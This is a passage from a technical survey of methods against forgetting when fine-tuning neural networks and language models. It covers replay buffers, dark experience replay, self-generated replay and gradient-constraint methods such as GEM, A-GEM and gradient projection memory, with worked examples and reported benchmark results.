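Replay also takes compute. If a share $p$ of every batch comes from the memory, the compute per new example rises by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, which is about 1.33 when $p = 0.25$ and 2 when $p = 0.5$.

### Choosing what to store

Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of $M$ examples from the training stream. The first $M$ examples all go into the memory. After that, the algorithm keeps the $n$-th example with probability $M/n$ and overwrites a randomly chosen old one. Each earlier example was in the memory with probability $M/(n-1)$ and, if there, survives this step with probability $(n-1)/n$, so every example seen so far is now in the memory with probability $M/n$. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, use this method because it works without knowing how long the stream is or when tasks change.

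The alternative is to give each task a fixed share of the memory. If the memory holds 200 examples and the two tasks have 9,000 and 1,000, reservoir sampling would store about 180 from the first and 20 from the second, while equal shares would store 100 from each. Equal shares represent the smaller task better, but they require a task label for every example.

Buzzega and colleagues offer some evidence that balancing classes matters in a small memory. They tested iCaRL, which stores the same number of images from every class, on ten classes of small photographs. With 200 stored images, iCaRL reached 49.0% accuracy and plain replay 44.8%. With 5,120, iCaRL reached 55.1% and plain replay 82.5%. They attribute iCaRL's good result in the small memory to its balanced selection, but iCaRL also classifies images differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

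With a small memory, the network may also memorise the stored examples without keeping the ability they represent. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned a 41-million-weight language model on scientific papers, with 1% of the training data coming from a store of pre-training text. They varied the store from 32,000 to 3.2 million tokens. When there was little new data, fine-tuning was short and a very small store was enough. With more new data, training went through the small stores so many times that the model overfitted them, and its loss on other pre-training text rose. One run drew about 600,000 replay tokens over 1,800 steps, enough to repeat the smallest store about 18 times.

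### Dark experience replay

Plain replay trains the network on each stored input and its correct label. Dark experience replay (DER), the method of Buzzega and colleagues, stores the network's raw output scores (its logits) in place of the label, and trains the network to reproduce them:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim M}\left[\lVert z - h_\theta(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z$ holds the scores recorded when $x$ entered the memory, $h_\theta(x)$ holds the current scores, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The scores carry more information than a label because they record how strongly the image resembles the other classes. Matching scores is slightly stricter than matching probabilities. For example, scores of (5, 1) and (7, 3) give identical probabilities, but the squared distance between them is 8.

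DER records scores throughout training, so some come from a network that has not finished learning the task. After a sudden change of task, the recorded scores may still favour earlier classes. The variant DER++ therefore also stores the correct label and adds the ordinary loss on it.

Buzzega and colleagues trained an image network from scratch on five tasks of two classes each, then asked it to choose among all ten classes. Average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent, was:

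| Stored images | Plain replay | DER | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.8 | 61.9 | 64.9 |
| 500 | 57.7 | 70.5 | 72.7 |
| 5,120 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.2 |

Standard training reached 19.6%, and training on all classes together reached 92.2%. The stored scores helped most when the memory was small. They hardly helped when the network was told which pair of classes each image belonged to. In that setting, with 200 stored images, plain replay scored 91.2% and DER 91.4%. DER's advantage here seems to come from relating classes from different tasks to each other.

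DER is awkward to apply directly to a language model because the vocabulary is too large, which is also the problem with recording probabilities in advance. Someone fine-tuning a pre-trained model can more easily keep the original model and recompute its outputs on the replayed text, which results in a KL penalty on replay data.

### Using real pre-training data

For a pre-trained model, the natural choice of memory is a sample of the pre-training data. Riemer and colleagues list reasons why developers rarely release this data: it may be proprietary, companies have paid people to annotate some of it, and publishing it can raise licensing and privacy problems. People without access to it have to replay a similar public corpus or text generated by the model. Most experiments that replay real pre-training data are by the people who trained the original model.

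An early and influential case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for answers that people are likely to prefer, lowered its scores on several public benchmarks. OpenAI's remedy was to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

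The first part is the reward $r$ minus a KL penalty that keeps the model near $\theta^*$, its state before reinforcement learning. The second part replays old data by rewarding the model for predicting pre-training text. OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pre-training examples for each of 256,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, or about two million examples in all.

Replay reduced the performance drops on all the benchmarks, and the model surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a commonsense test. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2. People's preferences between the models' answers changed little. When OpenAI instead strengthened the KL penalty, the reward fell considerably and performance on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered. Replay with some value of $\gamma$ restored performance on both with little loss of reward. The penalty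 applied only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, so this result fits the view that a penalty on new-task inputs protects other abilities poorly.

Bethune and colleagues measured how much pre-training data is needed to prevent forgetting. They pre-trained five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, and fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, including emails, program code, legal documents and mathematics problems. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pre-training data from zero to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. They stopped each run where the loss on held-out new text was lowest, and measured forgetting as the rise in the loss on pre-training text. They concluded that a 1% share prevents forgetting, with almost no effect on the new-task loss. When new data were scarce, some replay lowered the new-task loss, probably because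 it limited overfitting.

Their formula for the pre-training loss after fine-tuning is

$$L_{\text{pt}} = L_{\text{pt}}^0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $L_{\text{pt}}^0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of new tokens and $N$ the number of weights. They fitted the other constants separately for each kind of text, and the formula matched the measured losses with an average error of about 0.5%. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with the size of the model, and replay acts like an increase in size. For scientific papers, $B$ is 544, so replaying 1% reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger would.

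According to the fitted constants, replay reduces forgetting but does not fully prevent it. For scientific papers, $\alpha$ is 0.74, and multiplying $N$ by 6.4 leaves 25% of the middle term. For mathematics problems, which differ greatly from web text and cause severe forgetting, 1% replay leaves only 4%. For Wikipedia, it leaves 49%. Changing the replay share does not remove the constant $E$, which is about 0.05 for every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the fine-tuning learning rate, which was higher than the rate at the end of pre-training and so undid some of the gains made there.

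The strong effect of so little replay suggests that these tasks rarely conflicted with what the models already knew. But the conditions were favourable, because the replayed text came from the same corpus used to measure forgetting and the learning rate was modest. The models had also only learned to predict text, so they had no instruction or safety training to lose. Riemer and colleagues still saw substantial forgetting in instruction-tuned models when half of the training examples were web passages, which rarely show a model following instructions.

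Continual pre-training is a harder test because the new data are as plentiful as the old. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, trained models of four sizes on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. They kept all the earlier text on disk and compared runs in which it made up none, a quarter or half of each batch. For the 560-million-parameter model, the final loss on English was 4.20 without replay, 3.53 with a quarter replayed and 3.12 with half.

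Not all of that difference is retention. The replay runs already had a lower English loss when the English stage ended, before there was anything to forget, possibly because they had repeated some English text during that stage. The rise in English loss from that point to the end of German training is a better measure:

| Model size (weights) | No replay | 25% replay | 50% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
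| 99 million | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 560 million | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 1 billion | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 6 billion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Replay reduced forgetting in the three smaller models, but the largest forgot little English even without it. Abbes and colleagues conclude that 25% replay is a better use of compute than a larger model, but that a larger model is a better use than raising replay from 25% to 50%. They base this on the loss at the end of training, so it partly reflects the replay runs' early lead. Replay also improved learning in three of the models, where it lowered the German loss, but in the 1-billion-weight model it raised that loss from 2.00 to 2.22 with 25% replay and 2.33 with 50%.

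### Substitute text and the choice of loss

*Forgetting in Language Models*, published in May 2026, compares two replay losses. The next-token loss trains the model to predict the replayed text, while the KL loss trains it to keep the original model's probabilities on that text. Suppose the original model gives two continuations a probability of 0.5 each, but the first follows 80% of the time in the replayed corpus. The next-token loss pulls the first probability to 0.8, and the KL loss keeps it at 0.5. If the corpus is the model's own pre-training data, the two targets should be close. With someone else's corpus they can be far apart, and the next-token loss then trains the model to learn that corpus in addition to the fine-tuning task.

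The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Meta has not released Llama's pre-training data, so they replayed public data from another model, OLMo 3. They measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Replaying the OLMo data with the KL loss almost eliminated forgetting, but replaying it with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than standard fine-tuning.

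Riemer and colleagues, by contrast, prevented about two thirds of the forgetting with a next-token loss on public web text. The two results are compatible if replaying substitute text itself does moderate damage. Standard fine-tuning had badly damaged their models, so even imperfect replay could prevent a lot of forgetting. Where standard fine-tuning does less harm, the same replay could cause more forgetting than it prevents. This explanation is only a guess, since the models, corpora and benchmarks also differed, but the KL loss looks like the safer choice for substitute text.

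### Text generated by the model itself

A language model can also produce its own replay data, because pre-training teaches it to imitate the distribution of its training text. *Forgetting in Language Models* freezes a copy of the model before fine-tuning and samples sequences from it one token at a time. For models pre-trained for the paper, each sequence starts with a label for the corpus it should resemble. For the Llama model, each sequence starts with only the marker that opens a document. Although Llama had been trained to answer users, it wrote text much like a pre-training corpus, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the opening lines of a Python program.

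On such text the two replay losses have the same target. If $p_{\theta^*}$ is the original model and $x$ is text drawn from it, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^*}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta^*}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right] - \text{constant}$$

and the expectation on the right is the next-token loss. The gradients are therefore equal on average, but the next-token loss is noisier, because it treats each sampled token as the only right answer while the KL loss uses the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

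The clearest demonstration used a 2-million-weight model that learned in turn to add three-digit numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000. With standard training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. When it generated examples of the earlier tasks before starting each new one, it forgot nothing. The researchers then pre-trained a 205-million-weight model on 30 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL loss caused the least forgetting with both real and self-generated text, and the next-token loss caused only slightly more. In the Llama experiment, self-generated text also worked as well as the OLMo data when the researchers used the KL loss.

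Riemer and colleagues found their generated text too uniform to help, but they give no scores and do not say how they produced it, so their account cannot settle the disagreement. The most likely explanation is the generation method. Prompting an instruction-tuned model for examples tends to bring out a narrow range of its behaviour, whereas starting from the bare marker leaves the subject open. Sampling settings also matter, because many programs sharpen a model's probabilities before sampling. Squaring and rescaling probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, gives 0.988 and 0.012, so rare material almost disappears from the memory.

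Still, the evidence for unprompted text from an instruction-tuned model comes from one Llama model with 1 billion weights, and other model families may respond differently to a bare marker. A useful test would generate text with and without prompts from one of the Qwen models that Riemer and colleagues used, then compare how varied the text is and how much forgetting results. The Llama experiment also measured only multiple-choice knowledge. Text resembling web pages and code contains few conversations, so it may do little to protect the way a model talks to users.

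### Capacity and learning rate

Replay cannot prevent forgetting in a network with no spare capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, or at most about 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million weights. The researchers pre-trained models of that size on mixtures of English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL loss on self-generated text. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. One pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the mixing weight determined how much Spanish it gained and how much English it lost.

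Longer pre-training again led to more forgetting when they fine-tuned models of one size to a fixed loss on Spanish. With strong replay, the small or heavily trained models kept their English but failed to reach the Spanish target within 100 passes through the data. In separate runs on mathematics, adding replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing the model's size did.

This matters because companies often train small models for a very long time to make them cheaper to run, sometimes on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. But the capacity experiments used tiny models, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from model size and pre-training loss without measuring it directly.

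A low learning rate in fine-tuning also reduced forgetting, with or without replay, as did a high learning rate in pre-training. Once the fine-tuning rate was low enough, however, halving it doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same loss on Spanish and didn't reduce forgetting further. With replay, fine-tuning at a high learning rate reached the target loss quickly and caused little forgetting. Part of replay's value is therefore speed, since training slowly without it could avoid some of the same forgetting.

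### Replay in a 120-billion-weight model

Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes a complete training recipe that uses replay. Locai Labs, a British company, fine-tuned NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion weights, to improve its Welsh, its knowledge of British culture and its use of a computer's command line. NVIDIA has published the model's training data, so the recipe could combine real and generated examples. Three of its nine datasets are replay:

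- 15,000 instruction-following conversations from Nemotron's original training data;
- 8,200 replies that Nemotron wrote to prompts from a public collection of conversations;
- 2,060 longer examples of Nemotron's step-by-step reasoning.

Together they make up 22% of the examples, though only about 10% of the tokens. Using prompts from an outside collection is another way to avoid the diversity problem, because the prompts provide the variety and the model only supplies the answers. It also produces conversations, which unprompted text mostly lacks. Drayson trained on all nine datasets together for one pass, using LoRA, a low learning rate and the ordinary next-token loss on the model's replies.

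Accuracy on a Welsh general-knowledge test rose from 56.0% to 61.3%, and the success rate on command-line tasks rose from 43.6% to 52.7%. Scores stayed level on grade-school mathematics, at 94.0% compared with 93.6%, and on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Drayson credits replay for preserving these abilities, but there was no 120-billion-weight run without replay, so LoRA and the low learning rate alone may have been enough.

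The only comparison comes from trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and Drayson warns that other settings also changed between runs. Fine-tuning without generated replay lowered the IFEval score from 88.7% to 86.1%, and adding replay brought it back to 88.2%. The mathematics score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and was 81.1% with it. The replayed examples were conversations and instructions, so they most likely protected instruction following and did little for mathematics. Similarly, when Scholz and colleagues mixed control examples into translation training, they restored only the controls that the examples covered.

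## Gradient constraints: gradient episodic memory and its successors

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced gradient episodic memory (GEM) in 2017. Like replay, GEM keeps a small store of old examples, but it does not add their loss to the training loss. At each step, it checks whether the new task's update would raise the loss on the stored examples, and changes the update only if it would. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato chose this design because they expected a model trained directly on a small set of stored examples to overfit them. They also decided against holding the model's old outputs fixed, because that would prevent it from improving on old tasks.

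### From a limit on losses to a limit on updates

Suppose the model has a memory for each old task $k$, and let $L_k$ be the average loss on that memory. GEM starts from the problem

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{new}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_k(\theta)\le L_k(\theta^*)\ \text{ for every old task } k$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the weights from before the new task. Two simplifications make this manageable. GEM requires only that no single step raise an old loss, so it has no need to keep $\theta^*$. It also treats each loss as linear over one small step. If the step subtracts $\alpha z$ from the weights, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $z$ the update direction, then

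$$L_k(\theta-\alpha z)\approx L_k(\theta)-\alpha\, g_k^\top z$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of $L_k$ at the current weights. To first order, the old loss does not rise as long as the inner product $g_k^\top z$ is zero or positive, which means that the two vectors are at most 90 degrees apart.

Standard fine-tuning uses the new-task gradient $g$ as its update. GEM does the same if $g$ satisfies every constraint. Otherwise it takes the nearest permitted vector:

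$$\min_z\;\tfrac12\lVert z-g\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_k^\top z\ge 0\ \text{ for every } k$$

This is a quadratic programme, with one unknown for each weight in the network. Its dual form has only one unknown for each old task. To derive it, give each constraint a multiplier $v_k\ge0$ and subtract $\sum_k v_k\,g_k^\top z$ from the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to $z$ to zero gives

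$$z=g+\sum_k v_k\,g_k$$

so GEM repairs an update by adding some of the old gradients to it. Substituting this back leaves a problem in the multipliers alone:

$$\min_{v\ge0}\;\tfrac12\Big\lVert g+\sum_k v_k\,g_k\Big\rVert^2$$

For the network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained on photographs, the dual reduces 1.1 million unknowns to at most 19.

Take two old tasks with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-1,2)$, and a new-task gradient of $(3,1)$. The inner products are 3 and −1, so the update would help the first old task and harm the second. The dual solution is $v_1=0$ and $v_2=0.2$, which gives

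$$z=(3,1)+0.2\,(-1,2)=(2.8,\,1.4)$$

The inner product with the second old gradient is now exactly zero, and with the first it is still positive, at 2.8.

### A-GEM's single constraint

GEM needs a separate gradient for every old task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced these with one gradient, $g_{\text{ref}}$, computed on a random batch from all the memories together. With a single constraint, the dual has one unknown and a solution that fits on one line:

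$$z=g-\frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}\qquad\text{if } g^\top g_{\text{ref}}<0$$

and $z=g$ otherwise. The formula removes the part of the new gradient that points against the old one.

In the example, the average of the two old gradients is $(0,1)$. Its inner product with $(3,1)$ is 1, so A-GEM finds no conflict and leaves the update alone. The table shows the first-order change in each loss at a learning rate of 0.1:

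| | Update | New task | Old task 1 | Old task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM (same as standard fine-tuning) | (3, 1) | −1.00 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| GEM | (2.8, 1.4) | −0.98 | −0.28 | 0 |

GEM protects the second task with little loss on the new one, while A-GEM allows harm to one old task if the others gain enough. Consistent with this, Chaudhry and colleagues found in tests on digits and photographs that GEM had less forgetting on its worst task and A-GEM had higher average accuracy. They also found that A-GEM was about 100 times faster and used about a tenth of the memory. As tasks accumulated, the new gradient conflicted with at least one old task at almost every step, so GEM nearly always had to solve the quadratic programme.

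If a developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model once and treats all its old abilities as a single task, the two methods differ only in how they sample the memory. The choice between them matters if the developer keeps separate memories for abilities such as mathematics, code and refusals. The gradient for each memory has one number per trained weight, so full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model needs 14 GB per gradient at two bytes per number. Ten separate constraints would need 140 GB, but far less with LoRA.

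### The results of 2017

On the twenty rotated-digit tasks, with one pass over the data, GEM had an average accuracy of 0.86 and a backward transfer of +0.05, so later training slightly improved accuracy on the earlier tasks. EWC had an average accuracy of 0.55 and a backward transfer of −0.19. With five passes, GEM's accuracy reached 0.89, the same as training on all the tasks shuffled together, and EWC's reached 0.61.

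Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each. GEM's accuracy rose from 0.487 with 200 stored images to 0.579 with 1,280 and 0.654 with 5,120. Over the same range, the accuracy of iCaRL, the replay method with a class-balanced memory, rose only from 0.436 to 0.508.

These were strong results for their time, but the conditions suited GEM. In the digit experiments, it stored 256 of the 1,000 examples for each task, or 5,120 in total. A similar share of a language model's pre-training data would not fit in a small memory. Training for a single pass also put EWC at a disadvantage, since in the A-GEM experiments it needed several passes and a larger network to work well.

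### Where the guarantee fails

GEM's guarantee that old losses won't rise holds only for very small steps. A larger step can break it, as in the earlier two-weight model, where the old task needs $a=1$ and the new one needs $a+b=3$. The old loss is at its minimum when fine-tuning starts, so its gradient is zero and every update satisfies the constraint. GEM therefore takes the same first step as standard fine-tuning, to $a=1.4$, $b=0.4$, which raises the old loss to 0.16. After that, the two tasks' gradients conflict, and GEM blocks any further increase in $a$. Training ends at $a=1.4$, $b=1.6$, with the new task solved and the old loss still at 0.16.

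That is much better than the old loss of 1 under standard fine-tuning, but GEM never repairs the initial damage because it compares each step with the previous one, not with the original model. A learning rate of 0.01 would have limited the damage to 0.0016. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model also starts near a minimum of the old loss, where the first-order check is least informative.

The constraint also covers only the stored examples. After a correction, the update lies exactly on the constraint's boundary, so any error in the old task's gradient can put it on the wrong side. In the worked example, suppose the second task's gradient is $(-1.2,2)$ over all its data but $(-1,2)$ over its stored examples. The inner product of the full-data gradient with GEM's update is then −0.56, and the task's true loss rises. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound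 on this error. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the memory size, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

A-GEM estimates the old gradient from a random batch, which adds noise. Near a minimum, the gradients of individual old examples mostly cancel, so what remains in a small batch may be largely noise. Two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost at right angles, so removing a noisy direction barely changes the update. A-GEM is therefore more likely to provide little protection than to disrupt learning.

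The choice of optimiser can also break the constraint. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used plain gradient descent, but most language-model training uses Adam, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. If those sizes are 1 for the first weight and 4 for the second, Adam turns GEM's permitted update of $(2.8,1.4)$ into $(2.8,0.35)$, whose inner product with the second old gradient is −2.1. Without GEM it would have been −2.5, so most of the harm remains. Adam also averages each gradient with earlier ones, which may point in directions that the current constraints forbid. A simple remedy is to apply the projection to Adam's step, just before changing the weights.

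### Plain replay from the same memory

Several of the researchers who developed A-GEM soon published evidence against it. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) compared A-GEM with plain replay, which adds a batch from the memory to every batch of new data. Both methods trained on each new example once and had the same amount of storage. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, and the replay results use a class-balanced memory. The larger memory held 15 examples per class for the digits, 13 for the two general photograph collections and 10 for the birds.

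| | No protection | A-GEM, 1 per class | Replay, 1 per class | A-GEM, larger memory | Replay, larger memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 53.5 | 62.1 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.6 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| miniImageNet | 34.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 55.9 |
| Bird species | 55.7 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 75.5 |

Replay's lead over A-GEM is clear on the digits and the birds, but on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet it is smaller than the variation between runs. The lead also depends on how replay fills a very small memory. With reservoir sampling and an average of one example per class, replay scored below A-GEM on three of the four benchmarks because some early classes dropped out of the memory. The bird experiment is the most relevant to fine-tuning because its network was pre-trained on ImageNet. There, ten times as much memory raised replay's accuracy by 10.5 points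 and A-GEM's by only 0.4. Replay also trained in 255 seconds, half the time A-GEM took.

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute A-GEM's weakness to underfitting. When the old and new gradients agree, A-GEM uses only the new one, and when they conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the new gradient but does nothing further to lower the old loss. Replay averages the two gradients at every step.

They also tested whether training on a small memory causes overfitting, the concern that had led to GEM's design. A network reached 85% accuracy on one rotated-digit task and then trained on just ten stored digits from it. Its accuracy on the task fell to 40%, so a tiny memory on its own does cause severe overfitting. But when the network trained on the same ten digits together with a second task, it memorised them and still did better on the first task than a network trained on the second task alone.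 The new data apparently limited the overfitting. This worked best when the two rotations were similar. When they were so different that an upside-down 2 could look like a 5, adding the new data lowered accuracy on the first task from 40% to 30%.

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) found the same ranking with several passes over the data and roughly equal storage. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, replay reached 71.7% accuracy and A-GEM 64.0%. On shuffled digits, replay reached 87.2%, A-GEM 83.6% and GEM 83.4%. GEM did no better than A-GEM, so the averaging in A-GEM does not explain why it trails replay.

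### Requiring old losses to fall

One response is to require each update to help the old tasks, not just avoid harming them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato already did this in their GEM experiments through a setting called memory strength, $\gamma$. They added $\gamma$ to every multiplier after solving the dual problem, and set it to 0.5 in all three experiments. In the worked example, this changes the multipliers to 0.5 and 0.7 and the update to $(2.8,2.4)$. The update's inner product with the second old gradient is then 2, which leaves room for error in the estimate.

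Memory strength would also fix the problem in the two-weight model. With $\gamma=0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, each step after the first closes a tenth of the gap between $a$ and 1, and training ends at $a=1$, $b=2$, which solves both tasks. Replay finds the same solution. Whenever GEM detects a conflict, memory strength adds at least half of each old gradient to the update, so the model trains on its memory much as it does in replay. GEM's positive backward transfer in 2017 may be due in good part to this setting.

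Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning*, made the margin explicit for A-GEM. They scale both gradients to length 1, written $\hat g$ and $\hat g_{\text{ref}}$, and require $\hat g_{\text{ref}}^\top z\ge\epsilon$ for a chosen $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If the new gradient falls short, the update is

$$z=\hat g+(\epsilon-\hat g^\top\hat g_{\text{ref}})\,\hat g_{\text{ref}}$$

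With $\epsilon=0.5$, the example that A-GEM missed gives an update of $(0.95,0.5)$, which is just enough to stop the second task's loss from rising.

This method beat A-GEM on shuffled digits, CIFAR-100 and two collections of animal pictures. It also beat a simple average of the two scaled gradients, which is close to plain replay and itself beat A-GEM. This makes the method the most direct answer to the objection from replay. However, Hu and colleagues searched for $\epsilon$ by comparing final accuracy over several rounds, and the best value ranged from about 0.07 on digits to 0.5 on CIFAR-100. Averaging has no such setting, so some of the method's advantage over it may come from tuning.

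Liu and colleagues instead used more constraints. They either split each task's memory into groups or required every layer to satisfy the constraint separately, so that a benefit in one layer could not offset harm in another. On CIFAR-100, combining the two methods raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 75.5% and backward transfer from −1.4 to +0.3 points. Across a range of settings, the finer constraints gave a better trade-off curve than memory strength alone. On the digit tasks, the improvement was less than a point, and splitting the memory into three groups worked worse than splitting it into two. The results show how to improve GEM, but Liu and colleagues did not include plain replay, so it remains unclear whether GEM is worth using.

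### Storing directions instead of examples

Orthogonal gradient descent imposes a stricter rule. GEM constrains the loss and permits it to fall, whereas this method tries to keep the model's outputs on old examples from changing at all. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) stores the gradient of the outputs for each old example, then removes from every new update any component that lies along the stored directions. If $u_1,\dots,u_m$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span those directions, the update is

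$$z=g-\sum_{i=1}^m (g^\top u_i)\,u_i$$

If the only stored direction is $(1,0)$, a new gradient of $(3,1)$ becomes $(0,1)$. GEM would leave $(3,1)$ unchanged because it helps the old task. If the memory also contains $(-1,2)$, the two directions span the whole plane, so the update is zero and the model can't learn anything more.

A full set of directions has one vector for every output of every old example. For 1,000 examples and ten classes, that is 10,000 vectors, each with one entry per model weight. The 2019 paper uses one averaged output per example, but that still leaves 1,000 vectors. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls this storage prohibitive in deep learning.

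The stored directions also become outdated as the weights change, because the method computes them at the old weights and cannot recompute them without the old data. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proved that the method is robust to forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, where networks are extremely wide and their output gradients stay almost constant during training. In practical networks these gradients do change, which the paper identifies as an important limit on the theory.

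Saha and colleagues' gradient projection memory avoids both problems by storing directions found in each layer's inputs. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error that reaches the layer's output, so every row of the gradient is a multiple of the input. If every row of a weight change $\Delta W$ is orthogonal to the old inputs, then $\Delta W x=0$ for each of them, and the layer's output for those inputs stays the same, however large the change.

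After each task, the method runs a sample of its data through the network and collects the inputs to each layer. A singular value decomposition finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of their variation, and the method keeps enough of these to reach a threshold such as 95% or 99%. With the kept directions as the columns of a matrix $M$, later training replaces the gradient $G$ of each layer with

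$$G-G\,M M^\top$$

The two-weight model fits this description exactly, with an old input of $(1,0)$ and a new input of $(1,1)$. Gradient projection memory removes the first component of every update, including the initial one, so $a$ stays at 1 and training ends at $b=2$. GEM without memory strength did not reach this solution because the old gradient was zero at the start.

On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Saha and colleagues' method reached 72.5% accuracy with no measurable forgetting. Replay reached 71.7% with a backward transfer of −6 points, and EWC 68.8% with −2 points. On digit images with shuffled pixels, their method reached 93.9%, while orthogonal gradient descent reached 82.6% and used about 400 times as much memory. But a method that used replay did better when the network had to choose among all the classes without being told which task an image came from. Saha and colleagues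 think some replay is unavoidable in that setting.

Each new task adds protected directions, leaving fewer for later tasks. After five dissimilar image datasets, the method had closed off 78% of the gradient space. A pre-trained language model may have few free directions from the start, because the inputs to its layers already reflect a wide variety of text. Suppose 3,500 of a layer's 4,096 input directions are needed to reach the threshold on general text. Fine-tuning could then use only the remaining 596, and a new task that resembles old ones would mostly need the protected directions. Lowering the threshold frees some of these directions but removes the guarantee for the old abilities that depend on them.

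### Orthogonal updates and gradient alignment in language models

Orthogonal LoRA (O-LoRA) applies a related idea to low-rank fine-tuning. It gives each task its own pair of small matrices and adds a penalty that pushes the new pair's subspace to be perpendicular to those of earlier tasks. It stores no old examples, and the matrices take little memory. But the first fine-tuning task has no earlier subspaces, so the penalty does not apply and O-LoRA is the same as ordinary LoRA. The method therefore does not directly protect what the model learned in pre-training.

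Gradient alignment tries to make conflicts less common in the first place. Abbes and colleagues, whose replay results on English, French and German came up earlier, combined replay with updates in the style of Reptile, a method from meta-learning. The procedure takes several ordinary training steps, then moves the weights only part of the way from where they started to where they ended. To see how this can align gradients, take two batches with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and train on one after the other at learning rate $\alpha$. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total change in the weights is approximately

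$$-\alpha\,(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_1^\top g_2)$$

The first term is the change from one step on both batches. The second moves the weights to increase the inner product of the gradients, so a step on one batch is more likely to help with the other. Ordinary training also contains the second term, but moving only part of the way allows larger steps within each round for the same overall movement, which makes that term relatively stronger.

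*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* reports that gradient alignment consistently improved both retention and learning across model sizes, with negligible extra compute. Combining it with replay also improved performance on downstream tasks. This is encouraging evidence at a realistic scale, but it comes from continual pre-training on very large amounts of text, with the old text still available. Results with small image models are less consistent. Liu and colleagues found that meta-experience replay, an earlier method of this kind, beat GEM on shuffled digits (83.7% to 80.5%) but did much worse on CIFAR-100 (62.2% to 73.6%).

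### The singular-vector study

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared methods including GEM, EWC and Learning without Forgetting in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (October 2026). They trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights on eight tasks in sequence, including Chinese opinion classification, meeting summaries and Python code, with 1,000 examples per task. They measured retention on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), neither of which was in the training sequence.

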